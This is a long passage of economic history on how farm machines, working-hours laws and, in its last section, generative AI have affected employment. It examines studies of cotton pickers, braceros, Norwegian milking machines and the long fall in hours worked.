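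The 47 percent is less solid than it looks. Machine costs fell by 4.14 percent a year, and the estimates imply that this cut growers' demand for hand picking by 6.57 percent a year. To turn that into lost work, Grove and Heinicke need to know how strongly growers and pickers respond to pay. They estimate that a 1 percent change in pay changes demand by 0.03 percent and supply by 0.19 percent:

change in pay = −6.57 ÷ (0.03 + 0.19) ≈ −30% a year

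change in hand picking = −30 × 0.19 ≈ −5.7% a year

That is 47 percent of the actual decline of 12.3 percent a year between 1952 and 1964. However, neither response to pay is statistically distinguishable from zero. A pay cut of 30 percent a year is also far too large to be realistic, because the other causes in the calculation offset only about half of it, while pickers' actual pay fell by less than 3 percent a year.

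The single-equation estimates don't depend on the estimated responses to pay, and they attribute an even larger share of the decline to the machine. The link between machine costs and hand picking was strong in every version Grove and Heinicke tried. The machine was probably the largest single cause of the decline after 1949, but the data can't establish whether it accounted for a third of it or two-thirds.

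### Government help for growers

Federal policy reduced the demand for hand pickers. After the war Congress doubled spending on agricultural research, and government scientists helped redesign cotton production around the mechanical picker, including the plants, weedkillers and cleaning equipment. The government wanted American cotton to compete with foreign cotton and synthetic fibres.

The government also paid growers to plant less cotton. The Soil Bank programme, which operated in 1956–58 and 1964, paid them roughly what an average acre of cotton would have earned for each acre they planted with grass instead. In 1958 growers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 percent of the area planted in 1956. Those with poor land gained most from the offer. Growers in Georgia planted only 43 percent of the cotton the government allowed them, compared with 92 percent in California.

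Grove and Heinicke estimate that hand picking fell by about 17 percent in a Soil Bank year, other things equal, compared with an average fall of 9 percent a year. Their only measure of the programme is the years in which it ran, so the estimate could include the effects of other events, such as the very wet Delta harvest of 1957. When they allow for the unusually large fall that year, the estimate drops to about 14 percent. Even a temporary programme could have lasting effects, because workers who had moved to a city rarely came back when planting recovered.

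Displaced pickers got almost no help. Petitions for retraining or money to move never led to legislation, although workers who lose their jobs to imports have had federal assistance for decades. Peterson and Kislev had pointed out that if machines pushed people off the land, the researchers and manufacturers behind them shared responsibility for the social costs. Grove and Heinicke's results imply that the government bears much of that responsibility.

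### Where the pickers went

Black Southerners had been moving to northern cities in large numbers since the 1910s, in the Great Migration. They were leaving segregation as well as low pay, and the movement sped up after 1940. In a separate 1994 study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the mechanical cotton picker.

This is compatible with a large effect on picking. By 1950 only 31 percent of Black workers in the South worked in agriculture, so most potential migrants worked outside farming. Many people who lost picking work also stayed in the region, at least at first. Migrants tended to be those with the best prospects, and Grove and Heinicke think that many who stayed fared poorly. In 2003, when they wrote, the old cotton belt still had some of the worst rural poverty in the country. Those who moved rarely went straight from a farm to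 a factory, and many settled in segregated city districts where schools, housing and jobs were already poor.

Young people may have lost the most work. John Cogan argued in 1982 that the loss of farm jobs to machines was a major reason fewer Black teenagers had work after 1950. Robert Margo and Aldrich Finegan replied in 1993 that he had overestimated the machine's effect on how many Black teenagers in the South were working or looking for work, and emphasised schooling instead. A teenager who stays in school because education has improved is not technologically unemployed. But the two causes are hard to separate, because schools had long set their calendars around the cotton harvest, and a child with no cotton to pick had less reason to miss class.

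### When the workers left first

Many growers claimed they had mechanised because workers were scarce. The end of the Bracero programme is a test of whether scarcity can lead farms to mechanise. The programme had brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts since 1942, and by the 1950s it supplied almost half a million seasonal workers a year. The government ended it on 31 December 1964, mainly to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

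*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states by the Mexican share of their seasonal farm labour in 1955. It calculates that in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of these workers, pay should have risen by about 12 percent if growers had changed nothing, and by about 3 percent if they had only bought more of the equipment they already used. Pay actually rose no faster in the states that lost many braceros than in the others, and no more Americans took seasonal farm jobs.

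Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which growers use both hand and machine harvesting because the two cost about the same. When workers become scarce and pay starts to rise, growers harvest more of their land by machine, which reduces the demand for workers until pay returns to the level at which the two methods cost the same.

Tomatoes fit this explanation best. A harvesting machine that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but California growers made little use of it until the programme ended, when they adopted it almost at once. Growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not make this switch. Machines could not yet harvest crops such as lettuce and strawberries. Clemens and colleagues examined six crops of this kind, and output of five of them fell and stayed lower. Their evidence for cotton is only suggestive, and in the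 average western state machines were already picking about 90 percent of the cotton before the programme ended.

Representatives of the states that relied on braceros kept voting for the programme until it ended. This is evidence against the reverse explanation, that growers stopped defending the programme because they already planned to buy machines.

The wage result is less certain than the finding that farmers rushed to buy tomato harvesters. Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, considers the data too poor to detect an effect reliably and calls the conclusion "tentative at best". Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) replied that he had not reanalysed their data and had no evidence that illegal migrants replaced the braceros. Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*, reproduced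 the main results and found no compelling reason to reject them, but the margins of error were too wide to show that the effect was exactly zero. A small rise in pay remains possible, though a 12 percent rise looks very unlikely.

If scarce labour encourages mechanisation, push and pull are partly connected. Grove and Heinicke treat the falling cost of machine picking as an outside cause, but the wartime loss of workers had given manufacturers and the government a strong reason to develop the machine, much as weavers' high pay had made the power loom worth using. Gavin Wright, a historian of the southern economy, describes the 1940s as a decade of pull and the 1950s as a decade of push. People who left for war work in the 1940s generally went to better pay, and their departure helped bring in the machines that replaced the workers who had stayed.

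## Milking machines and young women in Norway after 1945

*Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) follows about 380,000 women born in the Norwegian countryside, where milking machines were removing one of the most common jobs for girls. Young women from dairy districts earned less than others at first but more by middle age. Studies of the cotton picker rarely show what happened to individual workers, because they use counts by state and year. Norway's records make it possible to follow individuals because each resident has a personal number that stays the same when a woman marries and changes her name. The *American Economic Review* published the final article in January 2026.

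### Milking by hand

On Norwegian farms, men worked outdoors, while women ran the house and looked after the cows. Rural people found the idea of a man milking laughable. Most hired milkmaids were between 16 and 25 and gave up the work when they married. Farmers' wives, daughters and unmarried sisters also milked.

American inventors patented milking machines in the late nineteenth century, but early models were a fire hazard and often hurt the cows. By the 1950s the machines worked well enough to pay for themselves on a farm with four cows. One person could milk seven or eight cows an hour by hand and about 30 in a mechanised milking parlour. In 1950 a machine cost about 2,000 kroner, a fifth the price of a tractor and roughly a female servant's yearly wage. Norway lifted its limits on imported farm equipment in 1951, and the number of milking machines rose from 6,357 to 39,924 over the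 decade. Men usually took over the milking once a farm had a machine.

The number of women hired on farms fell by 80 percent between 1948 and 1961, or about 12 percent a year. If 3 percent had left each year, an ordinary rate, 67 of every 100 would have remained in 1961, with work for only 20. But milkmaids left much faster. If a typical woman did the job from age 16 to 25, about a tenth left every year anyway, and nearly all the milkmaids of 1948 would have gone by 1961 without any dismissals. Much of the loss therefore fell on girls who would have taken the job next, like the American farm children who came of age as tractors spread.

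Milking machines can't explain the whole decline in the number of hired women. In 1960 the average woman in the study came from a municipality with only 11 machines per 100 farms. Even if the farms that hired the most women bought machines first, tractors and better jobs in the towns must also have contributed.

### Comparing dairy districts with others

Ager and colleagues combine the population, tax and education registers with farm censuses that counted cows and machines in each municipality. They measure how far milking machines affected a woman's early prospects by multiplying two numbers:

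exposure = cows per farm in 1929 × milking machines per farm when she was 16–25

The first number is based on herds in 1929, before milking machines spread, so the machines can't have affected it. Both numbers describe the municipality where a woman was born, so a woman who moved away from a dairy district still counts as coming from one.

The method compares women from the same municipality who came of age at different times, and tests whether the change between them was larger where exposure to the machines rose more. It removes everything that affected a whole generation equally, including any nationwide effect of the machines. The results therefore show how dairy districts differed from other places, but not the total number of women who lost work.

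The table gives the 2023 estimates for one standard deviation of extra exposure, a typical difference between women in the study. Income rank is a person's position, from 0 to 100, among all men and women born in the same year, usually measured at age 45.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of extra exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in farming after age 25 | 9.1% | −1.6 points |
| Moved to a city | 37.8% | +0.8 points |
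| Moved to another rural municipality | 31.1% | no clear change |
| Completed upper secondary school | 16.8% | +0.5 points |
| Completed a university degree | 10.8% | +0.5 points |
| High-skilled job, among those outside farming | 12.5% | +0.4 points |
| Low-skilled job, among those outside farming | 34.3% | −0.6 points |
| Income rank in middle age | | +0.7 ranks |
| Her children completed upper secondary school | about 62% | +0.3 points |
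| Her children's income rank | | +0.2 ranks |

The effect on farm work is large, more than a sixth of the average. The effect on migration is small compared with the number of women who were leaving anyway. The children's gains are smaller still, and the estimated effects on whether they got university degrees are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

To check whether dairy districts were already changing in these ways, Ager and colleagues ran the same comparison on the censuses of 1900 and 1910, as if the machines of the 1950s had arrived half a century early. None of the effects was statistically significant. The false effect on farm work was about a quarter of the real one. But the false effect on moves to a city was 0.4 percentage points when only 21 percent of women moved, which is proportionally as large as the real effect. The test therefore gives good support to the finding that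 machines pushed women off farms, and weaker support to the finding that they sent women to cities.

Tractors spread in the same years. When Ager and colleagues control for tractors, the effect of milking machines on farm work shrinks from −1.6 to −1.0 points, and the gain in income rank falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Both estimates remain clearly different from zero.

### The early losses

The tax register begins in 1967, so Ager and colleagues could trace yearly earnings from the start of working life only for women who turned 16 in 1970. In the 2023 version they compare 8,935 such women by whether their home municipality had above- or below-average exposure. Women from the more exposed municipalities had incomes that were 26 to 36 percent lower during the first three years, not significantly different after ten years, and about 25 percent higher after twenty.

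Those percentages are less dramatic than they look. Ager and colleagues average the logarithm of income plus one so that they can include women with no income, who score 0, while a woman with 10,000 kroner scores 9.2. If three women in every hundred go from 10,000 kroner to no income, the average falls by 0.28, which looks like a 24 percent loss even if no one else earns less. The study found that the share of women without income had risen by the same three percentage points after three years, and some of those women were at school. Most of the early loss could therefore come from a small increase in the number of young women with no income.

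The published article, *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (American Economic Association, 2026), avoids this problem by measuring income by rank. It reports that for each additional milking machine per farm, women lost 4 to 13 ranks in the first five years and began to overtake the others after about fifteen years. One more machine per farm is a very large difference, since the average in 1970 was 0.15. For a difference of one standard deviation, about 0.12 machines per farm, the loss was roughly half a rank to one and a half ranks.

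These women also started work almost twenty years after the machines began to spread quickly. There is much less evidence on pay for the 1950s. Losing a job tending cows cost a woman about 3,100 kroner a year, a quarter of what a working-class family with two children living in a Norwegian city spent. In the 1960 census, young women from more exposed municipalities were slightly more likely to be studying, and a slightly smaller share of their households had work.

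### Movers, stayers and the women the registers miss

Ager and colleagues think women who moved to the cities account for most of the income gain. Movers did have much higher incomes in middle age than women who stayed. But women with better prospects were probably more likely to move in the first place, and the sizes of the two effects don't fit this explanation. Extra exposure raised the average income rank by 0.72 and the share of women who moved to a city by 0.81 points. If the extra movers received the whole gain, each of them must have risen by

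0.72 ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 89 ranks

If only the women who left because of the machines had gained, each would have needed to climb more than 50 ranks, even at the upper end of the margin of error for migration. Hardly anyone rises that far, so other women must have gained too, such as those who would have left anyway but trained for a better job first, or those who stayed and found paid work nearby.

Part of the gain may also come from what the tax register counts. A farmer's wife who milked the family's cows might have no recorded income, while the same woman working in a school kitchen would. Extra exposure made women 0.9 points more likely to have any recorded income at 45. At average earnings of about 65,000 kroner, that is enough to account for nearly all of the rise in income that Ager and colleagues report at that age on a logarithmic scale. A wage of her own could matter a great deal to a woman,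 but if she had been doing useful work on the farm, it overstates how much richer her household became.

Ager and colleagues don't measure what happened to older women who lost farm work to milking machines. Farms replaced hired girls first, then unmarried sisters, aunts and cousins, and finally much of the work done by farmers' wives. The study counts a woman who lost her farm work in 1955, aged 40, as almost unexposed, because there were hardly any machines when she was young. If her income fell, younger women from her district look more successful by comparison. This probably accounts for little of the result, since the income estimates stay the same when the earliest generations are dropped. The study also can't identify which women had been milkmaids in the early 1950s, because the linked records start in 1960.

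Milking machines may have been a relief for women who stayed on farms. In *Engines of Empowerment*, Forslund, Meriläinen and Zipfel (2026) find that the machines reduced the time women in Finland spent on milking, and that women's share of local council seats rose more in municipalities that adopted more of the machines.

### Why it went well for the young

Ager and colleagues explain the gains with a model in which people move to the city only if city pay minus the cost of moving is higher than farm pay, as in Delli Gatti and colleagues' model of American farming. For a young woman, the cost includes training and the loss of family and neighbours who would help her in hard times. Suppose farms pay 80, the city pays 100 and moving costs her 30. She stays, because moving is worth only 70 to her. If the machine cuts her farm pay to 60, she moves and earns 100. The abstract of the published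 article, reproduced in NHH's *Gender-Biased Technological Change* (2026), describes this as breaking up "allocative inefficiencies associated with moving costs".

The model implies, however, that this woman is worse off. She could have moved before but preferred to stay, and she has exchanged something worth 80 to her for something worth 70. Her earnings rose because she bore the cost of moving, which she had been avoiding. She would be better off only if she had overestimated that cost or if it faded as she settled in. That may well have happened over twenty years, but earnings data cannot show whether it did.

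The model also assumes that new arrivals do not lower city pay. That was reasonable in post-war Norway, where the economy grew by about 4 percent a year and women found work in offices, teaching, child care and social services. Each generation that faced many machines came of age during this boom, so the study has no case of milkmaids losing work in a slump. English villages that lost hand spinning had little other work for women, and the shortage of work lasted for decades.

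The women's youth is an equally plausible explanation. A girl of 16 could stay at school or train as a teacher, with thirty or forty working years ahead in which to use what she learned. The study can't test this explanation because the 2023 estimates cover exposure only at ages 16 to 25, with no older group for comparison.

The evidence on schools is better. In municipalities with no secondary or higher-level school in 1963, extra exposure made women about one percentage point more likely to move to a town with a college or university. In those with a gymnasium, an academic secondary school, the effect was about zero. This suggests that some women left to study, although the difference is only just detectable and places with a gymnasium may also have had more jobs. Ager told the University of Mannheim's *Job loss due to milking machines* (2024) that the gains would have been impossible without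 this education. That claim is too strong, because extra exposure led only about one more woman in 200 to complete upper secondary school, while the average income of the whole group rose.

The last condition is that milkmaids had little to lose. Tractors offer a comparison, because they pushed men off farms during the same boom. In districts that had relied heavily on horses, one standard deviation of extra exposure to tractors cut the share of men who stayed in farming by 2.4 percentage points, twice the effect on women. The men's income rank did not rise, while the women's rose by about 0.4. This difference is too imprecisely estimated to be certain, but it fits the idea that leaving farm work mainly helped the people it had paid worst. Rural men could also find work in fishing, forestry and construction, and Ager and colleagues find no substantial movement of men to the cities as a result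 of either machine.

### Renting machines in India

An experiment in the Indian state of Karnataka avoids the problem that farmers choose where to adopt machines. Caunedo and Kala, in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, gave randomly chosen farmers vouchers towards renting equipment, and gave some of them cash as well. The trial involved about 7,000 farmers in roughly 200 villages and, according to ATAI's *Vouchers to Help Farmers Access Rental Equipment Markets in India*, ran from May 2019 to December 2020. An early draft, Caunedo and Kala (2021), reports that the vouchers increased hours of machine use by about 0.13 standard deviations, a modest rise.

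Farmers used more machines in the early stages of growing a crop, but most of the labour they saved was in later stages that they had not mechanised. Family members who supervised hired workers saved the most time. Household income from outside farming rose. J-PAL's page of the same title adds that farmers with vouchers were more likely to hire workers.

In Karnataka, the families that got the machines also gained the free time, and could use it to earn money elsewhere while still living at home. In Norway, the farmer kept the savings from his milking machine, while the young woman he no longer hired had to find another job. Brownstone's Indian trial, in which a seeding device lowered the piece rate for women who transplanted rice, was closer to the Norwegian case. Caunedo and Kala's results cover farming households over less than two years, so they are weak evidence about how mechanisation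 affects landless labourers, or anyone's lifetime earnings.

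## Working hours and leisure since 1750

A labour-saving machine need not cause unemployment if everyone works shorter hours. Suppose output per hour doubles and people want to buy only 50 percent more. Employers then need a quarter less labour, and can either dismiss one worker in four or shorten everyone's week by a quarter. In Britain, working hours did not begin a lasting fall until about seventy years after the spinning machines of the 1770s, and men probably worked more in 1830 than in 1760.

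### The longest working years

Before factories, most employers paid for output and had no reason to record how many days anyone worked. Stephenson (2025) points out in *Industriousness and precarity* that Allen assumes 250 working days a year and Clark assumes 300.

Hans-Joachim Voth, co-author of the study of threshing machines, found a way to estimate hours from criminal trials. Witnesses in London and the north of England often told the court what they were doing when they saw the crime. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, collected such statements by men from around 1760, 1800 and 1830, and treated them as random checks on how people spent their time. Crimes cluster at certain hours, so he gave more weight to statements from hours with few reports. Multiplying the share of witnesses who were working by the number of waking hours in a year gives the length of the working year. His figures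 imply 17 waking hours a day, so for 1760:

0.415 × 17 × 365 ≈ 2,575 hours

The share at work was 53.6 percent in 1800 and 54.1 percent in 1830, which gives 3,328 and 3,356 hours a year. Annual hours rose by 780 between 1760 and 1830, an increase of 30 percent, or fifteen hours a week. Voth's text gives 23 percent, which is the increase divided by the 1830 figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is wide, from 138 to 1,422 hours, largely because the 1830 sample has only 194 witnesses.

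The witnesses may also not be typical of the country. Thefts often happened in shops and public houses, so many witnesses were shopkeepers and publicans who were serving customers at the time. The earliest sample includes only 19 farm workers, although farming employed about half of all men. Voth's estimate for farm workers starts at 2,311 hours, jumps to 3,431 in 1800 and drops to 2,762 in 1830. On his figures by sector, the national increase would shrink from about 20 percent to 10 if farm workers had also worked 2,762 hours at the start. Women's paid hours in the London court records rose much less, by 3 to 10 percent between the 1750s and 1830.

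Men's hours therefore probably rose, but perhaps by much less than 30 percent. The yearly contracts in Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal Wages?* also point to a longer working year.

Not all the free hours of 1760 were leisure. Stephenson's building records show that between 1700 and 1710, one team of masons at St Paul's Cathedral worked about 45 percent fewer days in winter than in summer. Even in busy months, many building workers were on site for only three or four days a week. Some of the later increase in working hours may have come from steadier employment, which an underemployed mason would have welcomed.

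For men who already had enough work, longer hours meant a real loss of leisure. By the figures Voth uses, consumption per person grew by 0.38 percent a year between 1760 and 1831, about 31 percent in all. When he subtracts the value of the lost leisure, growth falls to 0.04 or 0.05 percent a year, a total of about 3 percent. Real wages were nearly stagnant in the same decades, so many families could buy more only by working more.

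Factory owners had a reason to want long hours, because idle machines earned them nothing. Yet Voth's estimates of manufacturing workers' hours did not rise between the first sample and the last. The overall increase came from farming, trade and services. But his manufacturing workers were mostly Londoners, and London had few mills, so the samples are a poor test of how factories affected working hours.

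### The long fall

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, assembled the most useful long series on working hours since 1870. The table gives their estimates of annual hours per worker.

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
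| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,837 | 1,797 |

The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers outside farming, and those from 1950 cover everyone with a job. Some of the later fall therefore reflects the growth of part-time work. According to the OECD, the working year in 2023 was about 1,800 hours in the United States and 1,340 in Germany.

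British output per worker began to grow noticeably around 1780. Voth cites an estimate of 3,185 working hours a year for 1856, only slightly below his own figure for 1830, and by 1870 the figure had fallen to 2,755. The first sustained fall in hours therefore began around 1850, about seven decades after output per worker began to grow. The 1856 and 1870 estimates come from different sources and cover different groups of workers, which may exaggerate the drop.

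The earlier increase in working hours took much longer to reverse. The British working year did not fall below Voth's 1760 estimate of 2,576 hours until after 1913. If the true 1760 figure was at the top of his margin of error, 2,868 hours, the working year had returned to that level by 1870.

Gilmore, who compiled figures for the OECD on the factory week since 1820, divides the fall in yearly hours into a shorter week and more days off. Dutch workers had four days of holiday a year in 1870 and 37.5 in 2000, while Americans went from four to 20. In 2000, holidays accounted for almost half of the difference in hours between German and American workers.

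### Laws, unions and higher pay

British laws on working hours began with textiles. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and those under 18 to twelve. It appointed inspectors, which earlier acts had lacked. But it did not limit adults' hours, so it could have had little direct effect on the national average.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and everyone under 18 in textile mills to ten hours a day. John Fielden, a manufacturer who had failed to win a minimum wage for handloom weavers, steered it through Parliament. Women and young people made up most of the cotton workforce, and few mills could run for long without them, so the law shortened men's days too. Some owners evaded it by working their staff in relays. An act of 1850 stopped this by fixing when the working day began and ended, in exchange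 for an extra half-hour of work on weekdays.

The 1850 act also ended the textile week at 2 p.m. on Saturday for women and young people, and many other workers won the same half-holiday over the next few decades. Few laws required it outside the mills, so most of these workers must have got it through agreements with employers. The gain in free time was smaller than it looks, because some workers had already been taking Mondays off. Historians whom Voth cites find that this custom, known as Saint Monday, lasted in Birmingham into the second half of the century.

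These reforms came just as real wages began to rise steadily, so rising incomes could also explain the shorter week. By 1870 Britain had the longest history of factory laws and some of the highest wages in Europe, and *Working Hours of the World Unite?* (Huberman, 2004) finds that it had the shortest working year of the countries studied.

Evidence from after 1870 distinguishes the two explanations better. British real wages rose a great deal between 1870 and 1913, but the working week shrank only from 56.9 hours to 56, before falling to 47 by 1929. If workers had been choosing to work less as they grew richer, hours should have fallen gradually. The sudden drop suggests that something around the First World War caused it.

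In 1919 the newly founded International Labour Organization urged countries to adopt an eight-hour day. France passed such a law that year, and the French working week fell from 62 hours in 1913 to 48 in 1929. Britain and the United States never ratified the ILO's agreement, but the week still fell by nine hours in Britain and ten in the United States, so neither a treaty nor a national law can have been essential. Huberman and Minns point to political and social pressure after the war, which affected all these countries. American steelmakers, for instance, gave up their long week only in the 1920s, under political pressure and after immigration had slowed.

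Unions could also win shorter hours without a law. Stonemasons in Melbourne obtained an eight-hour day in 1856, when labour was scarce in Australia. In Europe few workers belonged to unions before 1913, and Huberman and Minns argue that the vote mattered more. They find shorter hours where more men could vote. Their leading example is Belgium, where all men gained the vote in 1893 and parliament then passed laws that limited the week. But by their own figures, the Belgian working year shrank only slightly faster between 1890 and 1913 (0.49 percent a year) than between 1870 and 1890 (0.46 percent a year).

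The best-known US law on working hours came after most of the reduction. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required many employers to pay overtime beyond 44 hours a week, and beyond 40 from 1940. American production workers had averaged 48 hours in 1929 and 37.3 in 1938. Much of that fall was underemployment, since the government had urged employers to share out scarce work during the Depression. The week lengthened to 42.4 hours by 1950 and then settled near 40, so the law may have helped to keep a reduction that the Depression had begun. Our World in Data dates the typical schedule of five eight-hour days to 1940.

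Huberman and Minns cite two earlier studies that attribute shorter hours mainly to pay. Robert Whaples found that rising wages did the most to shorten the American working week, and Dora Costa found that union campaigns had little direct effect on employers. These findings and the British record suggest that higher incomes let workers afford shorter hours, while politics and labour disputes often decided when they got them.

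### How much of the gain became free time

Higher hourly pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. An hour off work costs more in lost earnings, which encourages people to work longer (the substitution effect). But better-paid people can also afford both more goods and more free time, which encourages them to work less (the income effect). CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can* uses the two effects to explain why Americans gained both goods and free time between 1900 and 2020.

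Suppose a man works 50 hours a week at £10 an hour and his pay doubles. He could earn his old £500 in 25 hours, or work as before and earn £1,000. If he chooses 44 hours, the income effect has slightly outweighed the substitution effect. He earns £880 and has taken most of his gain as goods. The share he took as free time is

ln(old hours ÷ new hours) ÷ ln(new output per hour ÷ old output per hour)

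where ln is the natural logarithm. Income is hours multiplied by hourly pay, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum, so the share taken as free time and the share taken as income add up to 100 percent. For this worker the answer is ln(50 ÷ 44) ÷ ln 2, or 18 percent.

The same formula applies to whole countries. Ramey and Francis (2009) estimate that American output per hour was 9.2 times as high in 2005 as in 1900. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) gives men's hours and income per person in Britain between 1931 and 2011. If the share of people in work stayed the same, these figures imply that output per hour rose about sevenfold.

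| Group | Change in hours | Share of productivity gain taken as free time |
|---|---|---|
| American workers, 1900–2000 (Huberman and Minns) | 2,938 to 1,878 a year | 20% |
| American workers in all sectors, 1900–2005 (Ramey and Francis) | 53 to 38 a week | 15% |
| All Americans aged 14 and over, 1900–2005 (Ramey and Francis) | about 29 to 24 a week | 8–9% |
| British men, 1931–2011 (Crafts) | 2,500 to 1,840 a year | 16% |

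The first row uses productivity growth up to 2005, which makes little difference. The third row is lower because a higher proportion of Americans had jobs in 2005, mainly because more women did. The share would be negative for Britain between 1760 and 1830, because hours rose.

Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find a similar pattern elsewhere. Across countries, hours have fallen by a little less than 0.5 percent a year over the long run. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, people take between a fifth and a quarter of the gain as free time. In their model, hours fall steadily because the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect, without any change in tastes.

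### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* predicted in 1930 that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer in a hundred years. It also predicted that they would share the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". Economists usually read both forecasts as applying to 2030, though Keynes clearly dated only the first. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population.

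Keynes's income forecast was good, as Crafts finds that British income per person was already 5.15 times its 1931 level by 2011. But the fifteen-hour week he predicted amounts to 780 hours a year, and British men averaged 1,840, only about a quarter less than in 1931. American leisure rose by only 3 percent between 1930 and 2005, while output per hour rose 5.6-fold.

Keynes's two forecasts together implied that people would take between 36 and 46 percent of their productivity gains as free time, at least twice the share they actually took. British men could have worked 780 hours in 2011 if they had accepted a lower income per person, about 2.2 times the 1931 level and roughly what Britain had in the mid-1960s. This assumes that output per hour would have stayed at its 2011 level in a much shorter week and that women would have cut their hours in proportion.

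### Why people kept working

Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by having more than others. He thought people would soon meet their absolute needs but conceded that relative needs might be insatiable. Later economists have used relative needs and the stream of new products to explain why working hours stayed long. Huberman and Minns report that American unions stopped pressing for shorter hours after 1950 as workers joined the rush to buy consumer goods.

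New products cannot explain why working hours differ between rich countries. Germans could buy much the same cars and televisions as Americans, yet worked about 400 fewer hours in 2000. The real price of recreation in the United States has more than halved since 1900, which should also have made time off more attractive.

Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after hours stopped falling in the 1980s. If so, most workers had little extra income to exchange for free time. This fits the slow fall in American hours, but it does not explain why the people who did well kept working. Time diaries in Crafts show that in 1974 British men with more education averaged 320 minutes of paid work a day over the whole week, against 356 for men with less. By 2014 the better educated worked longer, at 332 minutes against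 318.

A different version of the argument fits this better: when pay is very unequal, people who work long hours have more to gain by moving up. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman proposed this to explain long American hours since the 1970s. Huberman and Minns find that before 1900, hours were also longer in countries with more unequal pay, although something else, such as weak unions, may have caused both the inequality and the long hours.

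Workers also cannot always choose their hours. European governments required longer paid holidays after 1950, while the United States had no legal minimum in 2000. If an employer and its competitors all set a standard week, one worker who wants shorter hours has little power to get them. The same problem arises over who keeps the time that AI saves. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, argues from New Zealand's experience that Huberman and Minns were too quick to dismiss government action on hours in countries such as New Zealand and the United States.

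### Housework, school and retirement

Ramey and Francis argue that hours per worker are a poor measure of leisure. They include everyone aged 14 and over, subtract time spent on housework and schooling as well as paid work, and find that average leisure rose by only about four hours a week, or 10 percent, between 1900 and 2005.

Americans aged 25 to 54 had about the same leisure in 2005 as in 1900. Their leisure had risen by five hours a week by 1980, then fell back. Men in this group worked less for pay and did more at home, while women did the reverse. *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* (Economist Writing Every Day) extends these figures to 2023 and finds that women worked more total hours than men throughout. Paid work fell mainly among people under 25 and over 54. The young spent most of the freed hours at school, so their leisure rose much less than their paid work fell.

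Ramey and Francis's total does not reflect how hard it is to classify schooling. A 15-year-old in school has not gained leisure, but she is no longer working in a mill, and her education may raise her pay for decades. Estimates of housework before the 1960s are also rough, especially for women with jobs.

Americans aged 65 and over gained the most leisure, about 14 hours a week. Because people also live longer, lifetime leisure rose by almost 50 percent.

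Crafts makes a similar calculation for British men and compares it with what Keynes might have expected. At 1931 rates of death and retirement, a man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement. By 2011 the figure was 16.4 years, and longer life accounted for three-quarters of the increase. Expected lifetime hours outside paid work rose by 58 percent. Crafts estimates that Keynes's forecast would have implied a rise of 53 percent, since experts in the 1930s did not expect death rates among the old to fall much.

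Keynes's forecast was too cautious by this measure, but the measure counts housework as free time. On Crafts's central estimate, leisure excluding housework rose by 42 percent, compared with 56.5 percent under Keynes's forecast. The housework figure for 1931 is partly a guess based on American patterns. Even so, paid work fell from 38.5 percent of a man's expected waking hours after age 20 in 1931 to 22.8 percent in 2011.

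Longer retirement also helps explain why the working week stayed long, since people have to earn enough beforehand to pay for it. The length of retirement varies with education. In 2011 a 20-year-old British man with a degree could expect 19.2 years of retirement, compared with 13.7 for one with no qualifications.

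## Generative AI and knowledge work since 2022

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request. Generative AI programs like this can do part of the work of accountants, programmers, clerks and other people whose main product is text, analysis, code, decisions or advice. Four years later most people who held these jobs seem to have kept them, but employers are hiring fewer young people for such work. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in hiring.

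### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) could do or speed up.

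Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Compared with equal growth, the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations was

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

It had been 15 percent in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations gained about 10 percent.

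Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the age group contained mostly different people at the two dates. The number of workers in it could therefore fall without anyone losing a job. That is largely what happened, and Victorian bootmaking shrank in much the same way. Young workers' chances of leaving or losing a job fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as in others, while hiring in the two groups of occupations diverged.

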